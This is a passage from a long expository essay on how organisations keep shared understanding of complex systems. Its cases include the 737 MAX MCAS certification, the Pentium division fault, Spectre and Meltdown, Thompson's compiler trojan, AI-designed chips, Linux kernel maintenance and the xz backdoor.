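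Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the stronger MCAS on the morning of 30 March 2016. He later told the committee's staff he had not known that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official agreed, unaware that MCAS had changed.

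Other FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the panel found that fragments of the information had gone to groups that were not in contact with one another. Boeing says it also told airlines about MCAS, but most pilots learned of it only after the first crash. An alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after discovering this.

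### The case that nobody put the pieces together

This reading fits the technical record well. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. The analysis was spread across several documents, some carried over from the 737 NG. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA looked again and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have worked out from the safety assessment how MCAS affected other systems.

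A false angle-of-attack reading triggers MCAS, but it also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and messages that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagree. The most serious gap was that Boeing's analysis of false MCAS activations did not properly account for how these alarms would distract the pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board made the same point in its September 2019 safety recommendations. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they did not simulate the sensor failure, so the accompanying alarms were missing. The board asked the FAA to have manufacturers consider the combined effect of alerts on pilots, and Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the board had also called for better flight testing of such systems.

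The four-second assumption had little evidence behind it. The panel found no study supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and it cited research in which pilots took many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. An airline pilot on a routine flight does not expect a fault, whereas a test pilot knows which one is coming and what to do about it. Boeing also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, reasoning that the crew would bring the stabiliser back each time.

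Boeing needed to know what an ordinary crew would do when one failed sensor set off several alarms and MCAS kept pushing the nose down at low speed, and nobody at the company had established this. Better communication among people who each held part of the answer could have prompted somebody to find out, but they would still have needed to run a test.

### The case that people knew and others did not let it matter

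The emails and minutes support a harsher account. Boeing's goal was for 737 NG pilots to be able to move to the MAX with *Level B* training, which they could do on a computer without a flight simulator. In 2013 a group of employees met because they worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more regulatory scrutiny and more training. They planned to use the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. An entry in a Boeing database gives the reason: "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". An authorised representative, whose job was to protect the FAA's interests, approved the plan.

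In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures required representatives to try to solve problems within the company before going to the FAA. Those who did speak to the FAA had to give Boeing a summary of the conversation. These rules weakened both access and answerability, because the representatives who were supposed to vouch for the aircraft could not speak freely to the FAA, which relied on their word.

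Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS, by name and as a new system, to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers. The committee accepts that the FAA received such information, and that no specific rule obliged Boeing to share the 2012 simulator result. It also notes that senior officials did not attend the 2013 meeting, and says it is difficult to know whether the company's omissions were deceptive or merely showed poor judgement.

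Part of the accusation gained support in January 2021, when Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, in 2022. The admission concerns what the FAA was told when it was deciding on training, and does not establish that the engineers who designed MCAS believed it would crash an aircraft.

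### Missing knowledge and knowledge not passed on

The two accounts call for different remedies, so it helps to ask whether a frank conversation would have closed each gap. With one, the FAA official would have learned on 30 March that MCAS now worked at low speed, and the second Lion Air crew would have learned about the switches. In both cases, somebody had the knowledge and failed to pass it on. But nobody could have told anyone how airline crews would cope with the whole emergency, because Boeing had never tried it on them.

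The questions from 2015 and 2016 fall between these cases. At least one person at Boeing had connected false readings and repeated activations with trouble for the pilots two years before the first crash, so the simplest version of the innocent account is wrong. But the concern was not yet a finding, and a colleague could sincerely answer that the crew would correct the stabiliser each time, because Boeing's own analysis assumed the same. The 2012 result was also ambiguous, because it predated the stronger design and one slow reaction could look like an exception to the typical four seconds.

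Commercial pressure probably did the most damage by discouraging work that would have shown whether a worry was justified. Boeing's plan to make MCAS sound familiar gave the FAA's specialists less reason to examine it. The goal of avoiding simulator training removed a setting where airline pilots might have faced a false activation and reacted too slowly. The panel believes FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would likely have led to safer design changes. If so, Boeing's reluctance to share what it knew also made it harder to discover what nobody yet knew about the system.

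In the months between the crashes, airlines had the runaway-stabiliser instructions and Boeing's description of MCAS, but a second aircraft still crashed. This is some evidence that pilots needed more than the knowledge that MCAS existed. The evidence is weak because the disclosure was late and partial. In January 2019, Boeing was still arguing that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of pilot training were valid.

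### How much would one person have needed to understand?

One person was responsible for the whole 737 MAX, and he approved the change without knowing the two most important facts about the function, that it could push the nose down repeatedly and that it relied on a single sensor. Any chief engineer has to rely on summaries, but "an addition to speed trim" was a poor one because it left out both facts. His case suggests that making one person responsible for the whole aircraft gives little protection if the summary that person relies on is wrong.

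A narrower understanding would have been enough to see the danger. Someone had to know that MCAS acted on one sensor, that a false reading would also set off alarms, that MCAS could activate again after the pilots corrected it, that each activation at low speed moved the stabiliser a long way, and that a crew might need more than four seconds to respond. Learning this meant following one signal from the sensor through the software to the tail and the pilots, across the work of several teams, much as Pratt & Whitney's later integration teams followed particular loads through an engine. It did not require knowledge of unrelated systems such as fuel pumps or cabin pressure.

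Boeing had people who worked across these boundaries. The panel found that the company relied heavily on its chief pilot or test pilots to judge how design changes affected the whole aircraft. The panel did not object to pilots validating key decisions as long as engineers gave them sound information, but it doubted that scattered documents could provide that information.

The narrower task was harder than it looks in hindsight, because an airliner has many functions and in 2012 nobody knew that this one would need such attention. Choosing which functions to follow requires a rough understanding of the whole aircraft, or a substitute rule, such as a requirement to examine any software that can move a flight control without the pilot. The examiner also needs the authority to stop a design. The representative asked a good question about the sensor in 2015, but the design went ahead unchanged.

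### What changed

The FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service. Boeing changed MCAS to rely on both sensors and added information about it to the manuals. The understanding had been recoverable all along from documents that Boeing already held. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did most of its work between May and September 2019, including two weeks of intensive reading of those documents.

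Congress mainly addressed companies' failure to pass on what they know. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how a system that acts on the flight controls without the crew's command can fail. It also requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf, and penalises interference with them. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to tell the FAA about the stronger version of MCAS.

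It is harder to legislate for analyses that nobody has made. The panel recommended that manufacturers assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, and that they have safety specialists who are independent of the designers and able to influence the design. In 2024 the FAA issued two relevant rules. One requires large aircraft manufacturers to run a *safety management system*, a formal process for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. The other revised the standards for system safety assessments. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to put the management systems fully in place, so in 2026 there is no record yet to show whether manufacturers using them find dangers of this kind before an accident happens.

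## Processors and the use of design tools whose output nobody reads

Investigators could reconstruct how MCAS worked from documents that people at Boeing had written, but most of the finished design of a processor, the chip that runs a computer's programs, has no human author. Engineers describe what the circuits should do, and software turns the description into transistors and wires. Nobody reads the result, except for fragments that someone examines while looking for a fault. Chip makers have worked this way for decades, so processors are the best precedent for trusting a design that no person wrote.

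### Four layers

Designers divide a processor into layers, and each team relies on what the layer below guarantees.

| Layer | What its designers decide | What it guarantees to the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction set | Which instructions programs may use | Each instruction does what the manual states |
| Microarchitecture | How to carry out instructions quickly, for example by overlapping them | The results match the instruction set |
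| Logic | Which operations on ones and zeros happen at each tick of the clock | The circuits do what the microarchitecture requires |
| Physical layout | Where the transistors and wires go | Signals arrive intact and on time |

A programmer needs only the first row. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces this arrangement to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Since then, a processor has counted as correct if its instructions give the right results, however long they take. The same program can therefore run on a cheap, slow machine and an expensive, fast one.

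Even one layer of the design is too big for one person. A new Intel design takes more than 500 engineers two to three years, according to Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009). Each processor core has four main blocks, called clusters, and the logic description of a single cluster is usually a few hundred thousand lines long.

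### The Pentium division fault

Intel's Pentium, released in 1993, divided numbers about twice as fast as its predecessor. In school long division, you estimate the next digit of the answer, multiply, subtract and carry on with the remainder. The Pentium's method also allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct an earlier one that was slightly too large. A 3 in the tens place followed by a −1 in the units place, for example, makes 29. Because each digit only has to be close, the chip can look it up in a table, using the first few bits of the divisor and the remainder. At each step it takes a digit q between −2 and 2 from the table and computes

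new remainder = 4 × (remainder − q × divisor)

The remainder must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor in either direction, because later digits cannot make up for a larger error.

Five of the table's 2,048 entries, all at the upper edge, held 0 instead of 2. Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, found that dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 exposed the error. The chip scales this divisor to just under 1.5, and at one step the remainder comes very close to the limit of 4. The correct digit is 2, which gives 4 × (4 − 3) = 4, and the calculation can continue. The faulty table supplies 0, which gives 4 × (4 − 0) = 16. The chip reads the remainder on a scale from −8 to 8, so 16 wraps round to 0 and the remainder is lost. *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) gives the chip's result as 1.33373906…, when the correct answer is 1.33382044….

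Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, had discovered the fault. In June 1994 his count of prime numbers disagreed with a published value. He spent the summer searching some 3,000 lines of his own code. He found a real fault in his compiler, the program that translates code into processor instructions, and assumed it was the cause. In October a new discrepancy led him to a single division that his Pentium calculated incorrectly. He ruled out the compiler and the rest of the machine by repeating the division in other programs and on other computers, including one on display in an office supply shop.

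Nicely called Intel on 24 October. Six days later its support staff could tell him only that they had reproduced the error, so he emailed a dozen people and publications. On 2 November an Intel manager told him the company had already found the fault in its own testing and corrected chips were available as samples. Intel therefore had the understanding Nicely needed, but he could not get it through the support line.

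At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. It estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, estimated once every 24 days for someone who did 15 minutes of calculations a day, and stopped shipping the computers. The estimates differ because they depend on which numbers people divide. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, calculated one error in nine billion random divisions, but a noticeable error in about one in 400 when the numbers were just below small whole numbers, like 4.999999. Nicely thought Intel's estimate was closer for ordinary users. In December Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, and in January it announced a charge of $475 million.

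### Why the entries were missing

Intel attributed the fault to a script that left out a few entries when copying the table into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) disputes this. It reconstructs the table from the pattern of transistors under a microscope and finds 16 missing entries, only five of which the chip could reach. All 16 are where they would be if someone had drawn the table's upper boundary along the wrong line. Designers of such dividers lower some boundaries by 1/8 to allow for a shortcut in the addition circuits, and Intel seems to have lowered one by mistake. Pratt had suspected the same in 1995.

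The difference affects how Intel could have prevented the fault. If a script dropped entries, comparing the chip with the original table would have exposed the error. If the original table was wrong, that comparison would have found nothing. The Pentium contained a circuit for testing the table, but *Intel's $475 million error* points out that this circuit only confirmed that the chip held the intended values.

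Intel had not publicly documented this part, but Coe reconstructed the division method from wrong answers alone, and 30 years later the author with the microscope recovered the whole table. The reason for the mistake was harder to establish, and the explanation in Intel's white paper is still disputed.

Pratt draws two practical lessons. Engineers do not write tests for entries that they believe the chip can never use, so their tests will not reveal when that belief is mistaken. And people who have checked a proof only by hand can become so confident in it that they see little point in checking it by machine.

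### Proof instead of testing

*Formal verification* uses software to prove that a design meets its specification for every possible input. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016) reports that Intel was funding academic research on it before the Pentium fault. In early 1995 the company set up its own research group, which by 1998 had verified all the floating-point circuits of the next processor, the Pentium Pro. Intel has used the method routinely since 1999.

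Testing alone could never have covered such circuits, because two 80-bit numbers can form 2^160 different pairs. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three clock ticks a second, compared with 2.66 billion in the finished chip, so Kaivola and colleagues estimate that all the simulation before manufacture amounted to no more than a few minutes of real use.

For the Core i7, Intel engineers used proof in place of most testing on the cluster that computes the results of instructions. The work took about 20 person-years, and three faults got through to the first chips, fewer than in any other cluster. One fault arose because the specification was incomplete, and another because the team had not yet verified the circuit. The third lay in the rules for exchanging signals with the memory cluster, which the verified cluster followed correctly but which led to the wrong result. The engineers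 were assessing their own project, and arithmetic is easier to specify than most of a chip, but the faults they describe show that proof can establish only that a part meets its specification, and somebody still has to get the specification right.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two security flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, that affected billions of processors. Both arise from *speculative execution*. Fetching a value from memory can take several hundred clock ticks, and the program's next step may depend on that value. The processor predicts which way the program will go and starts on that path instead of waiting. This saves time if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the processor discards the results and returns to a saved state.

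When a processor discards the results of speculative work, traces of that work can remain in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. For example, the processor may fetch data before checking whether a program is allowed to read it. If the check fails, the program doesn't receive the data, but the contents of the cache have already changed. Because cached data is faster to retrieve, a hostile program can sometimes infer secret data from differences in timing.

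Meltdown worked because vulnerable processors, including most of Intel's recent designs, kept speculating past the permission check that protects the operating system's memory. Spectre, a more general attack, causes a processor to run speculatively past a program's own safety checks. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) confirmed it on Intel, AMD and ARM processors.

By the 1964 definition, these processors worked correctly because every instruction they completed gave the right result. Hill (2019), in *Micro-architectural & Architectural Implications of Meltdown & Spectre*, asks what designers should do when a fully correct computer can leak secrets through timing. Meltdown fits this description less well than Spectre because it resulted from a choice in the design of one part, which delayed acting on a failed permission check. But the designers made that choice believing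 that nobody outside could observe discarded work, and the same belief was also behind Spectre.

Mass-market processors had used speculative execution since the mid-1990s, and timing leaks were older. Hill and colleagues mention a 1970s operating system that stopped checking a password at the first wrong letter, so an attacker could work it out one letter at a time. They say many processor architects nevertheless considered such leaks a modest concern at most outside government. Kocher and colleagues explain that people assumed errors in speculation could not affect security because the processor undid them. Software specialists assumed that the processor would faithfully carry out their safety checks.

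On the PW4098, teams on either side of an interface could have found the problem by describing their parts to each other. A similar conversation between a processor architect and a programmer might have found nothing, because both would have consulted the instruction set manual, which did not cover timing. Somebody had to doubt that the agreed interface was complete. Google's Project Zero, a security research team, independently found much the same flaws as Kocher's group at about the same time. This suggests that people who knew both fields could find the leak, though research on cache timing had also advanced considerably by then.

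Such people were scarce even after the disclosure. Hill wrote CRA's *A Primer on the Meltdown Spectre Hardware Security Design Flaws* (2018) for other computer scientists because the discoverers' papers required considerable expertise. Kocher's group argued that lasting repairs would have to begin with the interface, and that instruction sets should state what a processor may reveal. After reading a draft of their paper, Intel engineers said they would redefine one instruction so that it was guaranteed to stop speculation. Software patches and new hardware have closed particular leaks, but Hill and colleagues knew of no single change that would close them all without a serious loss of speed.

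### Why people trust output that they do not read

Compilers produce nearly all the instructions that processors run. Chip designers have a similar tool, *logic synthesis*, which turns a description of what the logic should do into a network of simple circuits called gates. Other tools then place the gates and route the wires. Four things justify trusting the output.

Programming languages and hardware description languages define what each statement means, so it is possible to say whether a compiler or a logic synthesis tool has translated its input correctly.

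Software can also check the translation. *Equivalence checking* compares two descriptions of a circuit and either proves that they always behave alike or finds an input on which they differ. Suppose an engineer writes

(a and not b) or (not a and b) or (a and b)

and the synthesis tool produces the cheaper circuit "a or b". With two inputs there are only four cases, and both versions give 0 when a and b are both 0, and 1 otherwise. Real circuits have far too many cases to list, so the checker breaks them into sections and reasons about each one algebraically. O'Leary describes this kind of checking, both between two logic descriptions and between logic and circuit diagrams, as widespread in the industry. Because the checker does not depend on how the synthesis tool reached its answer, a mistake has to get past two different programs.

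The output is also normally repeatable. The same version of a compiler, given the same program and settings, produces the same instructions. A user who finds a fault can therefore send the program and settings to somebody else, who will see the same fault, and a tool's record on past programs is a fair guide to how it will handle the next one.

Finally, some people understand the tool. When a compiler produces a wrong instruction, its maintainers can trace the rule responsible and correct it, and everyone who recompiles gets the fix. Compilers do make mistakes, as Nicely found. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown faults after testing compilers with random programs for three years. They found none in the part of the CompCert compiler that its developers had proved correct. Distributed understanding therefore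 survives in a changed form. No one understands every gate, but the designers understand the description, the tool's developers understand the translation, and the checker tests the translation against the description.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the limit of this justification in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program, usually written in the language it translates, so an older copy has to translate each new version. Thompson showed how somebody could exploit this dependence.

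Thompson first imagined changing a compiler so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code, the text that its programmers write, would notice the change. So he added a second change, which made the compiler detect when it was translating a compiler and insert both changes into the new copy. He could then delete both changes from the source code, and every compiler built from that source with the altered copy would still contain them. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

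Taken literally, his conclusion would rule out all modern computing, but David A. Wheeler proposed a partial defence in 2005. A suspicious user translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains no trap, the final copy should match, bit for bit, the one it makes of itself. The method works only if the output is repeatable and the second compiler does not contain the same trap. Users therefore still have to trust people, but only to the extent of being sure that two separate groups have not planted the same trap.

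### Google's learned chip placement

A placement tool that learns from experience lacks one of the four justifications, because its developers may be unable to explain why it put a block in a particular place. For *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google trained such a tool to position a chip's large blocks, mostly memories. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power use, speed and area, and Google used it on its own AI chips.

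Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and found that human designers, a commercial tool and an older search technique generally did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that this test had not trained the tool on other chips first, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too soon. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, added a cautionary note to it in 2023 and removed the note in 2024, when it published an addendum by the original team. Outsiders still cannot repeat the main comparison, because the designs of Google's chips are secret.

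This dispute is about whether the layouts are better than the alternatives. Neither side needs to worry that a strange placement will make a chip calculate wrongly, because moving a block does not change its logic, and the usual tools check the wiring and timing of every layout, whether a person or a program made it. Poor placement makes a chip slower and more expensive, but it can be caught without anyone understanding the layout.

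### Designs from a request in ordinary language

A language model that writes the logic description takes over the engineer's job rather than the compiler's, which is the main problem with the claim that AI is only another layer of abstraction. The model has to decide what the request leaves open. If somebody asks for a controller that fills the clinic's water tank without spilling, the request does not specify whether the controller must cope with a faster pump, and no rule of English settles the question. Human engineers face the same difficulty. O'Leary notes that Intel can write exact specifications for arithmetic, but states its intent for everything else in English text, tables, diagrams and sketches of code.

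When a model writes the logic, an equivalence checker can still compare it with the gates as reliably as if a person had written it. But it cannot verify the logic against a request written in English, because it needs a precise reference. The model could write that reference too, but if it has misread the request, the logic and the reference may contain the same misreading, and the proof will succeed. The Pentium's self-test passed a wrong table for the same reason.

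An AI model is less repeatable than a conventional design tool, and people understand its workings less well. Given the same request twice, it will usually produce two different designs. A company can save the design it accepts, so the chip will not change, but success with one request is weaker evidence that the next will succeed than it would be with a compiler. If the design has a fault, no engineer can find the rule inside the model that caused it and correct it for every user. Nor can anyone apply Wheeler's defence, which requires two separately made tools to end up with identical output.

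So far, the results are strongest where engineers already had a design to compare against. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites and tests code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The engineers could check that the new version did the same job as the original. The gain was modest, because ordinary synthesis tools had independently found the same saving. On new tasks, Pinckney and colleagues at Nvidia found in *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (2025) that the best models they tried wrote correct hardware code on the first attempt at most 34 percent of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is better evidence that their output needs checking than of what they can now do.

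In 2026 the start-up Verkor reported in *Design Conductor* that its agent, an AI model that carries out multi-step work with tools, had designed a simple processor in 12 hours from a 219-word description. The description could be this short because the processor used RISC-V, a public instruction set whose manual defines what every instruction must do. The agent could also compare its design with Spike, a standard RISC-V simulator. The layout used a design kit made for academic research, so there was no manufactured chip to test.

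Most chips have no equivalent of Spike for their unusual parts, so somebody would have to write one before a similar check could work. Checking against Spike also tests only what instructions do, not how long they take, so a processor that leaked secrets through timing could pass. To look for such a leak, an engineer would have to study the processor's speculative execution logic, which no colleague wrote or can explain.

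## Operating systems and the people who maintain them

An operating system shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among the programs that run on it. Its core is called the kernel. The Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone, has about 40 million lines of source code. Reading one line a second without stopping would take 15 months, and by then other people would have rewritten many of the lines. Programmers have to read and change this code, unlike the gates in a processor, so they have had to find ways for each person to ignore nearly all of it.

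### Information hiding

By 1972 programmers knew that they should divide a large program into modules, pieces that different people could write separately. Parnas (1972) complained in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* that this advice usually came without criteria for where to divide the program. His example was a small program that indexes titles under each of their words. It repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end, then sorts the results. "Water tank control" also produces "tank control water" and "control water tank".

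The usual design had separate modules for reading, shifting, sorting and printing, and a fifth to run them in order. All of them worked on the same tables in memory, so every programmer had to know how the tables stored a character. In Parnas's design, one module stores the lines, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 7. Only that module's programmer needs to know how it finds the character. Parnas called this *information hiding*. Each module hides one design decision from the rest, preferably one that is likely to change. He compared how the two designs would be affected if the programmers later changed five decisions.

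| Decision that changes | Modules affected, one per step | Modules affected, with hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Reading | Reading |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing characters four to a word of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

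Parnas noted that the two designs could produce exactly the same running program. The second design benefits only the people who have to understand and change the code.

Parnas had little evidence. Students had used the second design successfully, but the index was small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two, and Parnas said it was his own subjective judgement that the design was easier to understand. He also admitted that he had been wrong to have his shifting module promise the lines in a particular order, because no other module needed that order and the promise ruled out some better designs. Spectre later exposed the opposite danger, that a hidden decision may have effects outsiders need to know about.

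### Conway's law

Pratt & Whitney organised its engine teams to match the engine. Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that such a match will appear whether or not anyone plans it, because two parts can fit together only if their designers have agreed on how. An organisation's designs therefore copy the structure of its communication. In one of his examples, eight people had to write two compilers. Five worked on one, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the other, which ran in three.

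Conway also criticised managers who treat two people working for a year as equal to a hundred people working for a week. Two people have to agree only with each other, but a hundred people form 4,950 pairs. Conway recalls that the Harvard Business Review had rejected his paper on the grounds that he had not proved his thesis. *Exploring the Duality Between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) later found some support for it. The study compared programs that did similar jobs and found that those written by scattered open-source contributors were more modular than those written inside companies. The cause could also run the other way, since scattered contributors may be able to work only on programs that are already modular.

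### Brooks's argument for one mind

The name "Conway's law" comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks argued that the most important quality of a design is *conceptual integrity*, meaning that the whole system follows one set of ideas, even if that means leaving out good features that don't fit. He concluded that a design must come from one mind, or from a very few that agree.

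Brooks had learned this from a decision he regretted. Ten architects offered to write the specifications for OS/360 in ten months, three months more than the schedule allowed. The manager of the 150 people who would build the control program said that his team could do it on time and would otherwise be idle. Brooks gave them the job. They also took three months too long, and their specifications were much worse. Brooks estimated that the lack of conceptual integrity added a year to debugging.

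Brooks also wanted every programmer on the project to see all the documentation. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, and the daily changes came to about 150 pages. In 1975 he called Parnas's alternative a recipe for disaster, but in the 1995 edition he wrote that Parnas had been right.

Brooks could concede this without giving up his main claim, which concerns the architecture, or what the system looks like to its users. A few people can decide how every program will open a file, and hundreds of others can write the code that does it. Brooks's architect therefore understands the whole in outline and takes responsibility for integration. His evidence is his own account of managing one project, and nobody can rerun OS/360 with the ten architects in charge to test it.

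### What Microsoft's records showed

Microsoft had better data, because its systems recorded who changed each file and who that person reported to. For *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), Nagappan, Murphy and Basili studied Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries, the compiled files that make up the product. They used eight measures to describe the organisation behind each binary, including how many engineers had changed it, how many of them had since left the company, and the level of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the changes.

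The researchers built a statistical model from two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest would be failure-prone after release. They repeated this with different random splits and compared the results with those of models that used more familiar measures. In the table, precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

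| What the model used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of recent change | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies on other binaries | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Faults found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

So a model that knew nothing about the code except who had worked on it did better than models that examined the code itself.

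Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) looked more closely at ownership in *Don't Touch My Code!* They defined a minor contributor as an engineer who had made less than 5 percent of the changes to a component, and measured ownership by the most active engineer's share of the changes. In Vista, the number of minor contributors correlated at 0.86 with failures before release and 0.70 with failures after it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In Windows 7 the figures were 0.93 and 0.25. Stronger ownership went with fewer failures in Vista (−0.49 both before and after release), but in Windows 7 the correlation after release was close to zero (−0.02).

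Many minor contributors to a component were major contributors to a related one. For example, an engineer whose program depends on someone else's module might make a small repair to that module without knowing why its owner built it that way. Bird and colleagues recommended that owners review such changes with particular care.

The correlations do not show that this ignorance caused the failures. When a component keeps failing, more people work on fixing it, so failures can create minor contributors, especially before release. Bird and colleagues controlled for size, complexity and the amount of change, but not for everything that makes a component difficult. Counting changes also misses engineers who have read a module carefully but never altered it. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014) applied similar measures to seven open-source projects and found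 at best a weak relationship with faults. Strong ownership may matter more in a company where managers can move people onto unfamiliar code than in a project where a maintainer can refuse changes from people who don't know the code.

### How a change gets into Linux

Linux has a public file called MAINTAINERS that lists the people responsible for each part of the kernel, the mailing list where they discuss it and the source files that belong to it. The file also gives each part's status, such as "Supported" if somebody is paid to look after it or "Orphan" if nobody looks after it. A contributor who has changed some files can run a script that prints the names of the people to ask.

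The contributor emails the change, called a patch, to those people and the list. Reviewers ask questions and often demand several new versions. If the maintainer accepts the patch, they add it to their own copy of the kernel. It then often goes to a more senior maintainer, and finally to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991 and decides what enters the official version. Everyone who passes the patch along adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. Torvalds reads few patches himself. According to the kernel documentation, he directly chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in one 2011 release and relied on his maintainers for the rest.

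This works like Hardwig's chains of trust, except that kernel developers record the chain. If a patch causes trouble, anybody can look up who wrote it and who accepted it. The arrangement gives the kernel good access and answerability, and the list makes gaps in coverage visible. It helps less with integration, since the person listed for a directory may not understand how that directory affects the next one. Integration relies on senior maintainers who handle several areas, and on a test version that combines the maintainers' copies before Torvalds does.

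### How few people a project can depend on

Programmers measure this kind of risk with the *truck factor*, the smallest number of people who would have to be hit by a truck, or just quit, before a project was in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) estimated it for 133 popular projects in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*. They first scored how well each developer knew each file:

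score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + A)

The truck factor method scores each developer on each file by whether they created it, how many changes they have made to it, and how many changes other people have made. The weights come from an earlier study of how well programmers knew their code. Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it ten times, and Ben changes it four times. Ana scores 5.5 and Ben 3.2. An author must score at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the file's highest score, so only Ana counts. The method then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, until more than half the files have no author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

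A project's truck factor is the number of developers who would have to leave before it was in serious trouble. It was one or two in 65 percent of the projects studied. Linux was a rare exception with 57, although a project with a high overall figure can still contain a driver that only one person knows. In a survey of the projects' developers, 84 percent of the usable answers agreed at least partly that the method had identified the main authors, but only 53 percent agreed at least partly with the truck factor itself. Some projects would probably cope better with losing developers than the number suggests, because other people have learned the code by using or reviewing it.

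A later study, *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019) by Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, examined what happens when a project loses everyone who understands it. It found that 315 of 1,932 popular projects had lost all their main developers at some point, and that 128 of these, or 41 percent, survived because new ones took over.

### The xz backdoor

A project can also be in danger while its one maintainer is still there. For more than a decade, Lasse Collin had maintained xz, a set of free compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. The next year, other accounts, probably part of the same scheme, complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid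 hobby. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the releases.

Early in 2024 Jia Tan released two versions of xz with a backdoor, a hidden way in. Most of it was disguised as test data, and a script found only in the packaged release, not in the public source code, built it into the program. On some Linux systems it would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard tool for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, a database engineer at Microsoft, noticed that his logins were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor had reached the stable versions of the main Linux distributions.

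The obvious remedy for a truck factor of one is to add a second maintainer, and xz nominally had one in Jia Tan, who understood the code very well. But nobody knew who he was, so he couldn't be held accountable, and only Collin, who was exhausted, was in a position to check his work. Freund found the backdoor without understanding xz, because he knew how long a login should take and investigated when logins were slower. Collin still understood the program, so he was able to review Jia Tan's changes and release a clean version two months later.

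### Naur's theory of a program

Avelino's figures are counts of people because what those people know is hard to measure. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, tried to describe this knowledge in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). In his view, the main product of programming is a *theory* in the programmers' minds, not the code. Programmers who have the theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world activities it supports and why each part is as it is, and they can see how to fit in a change nobody planned for.

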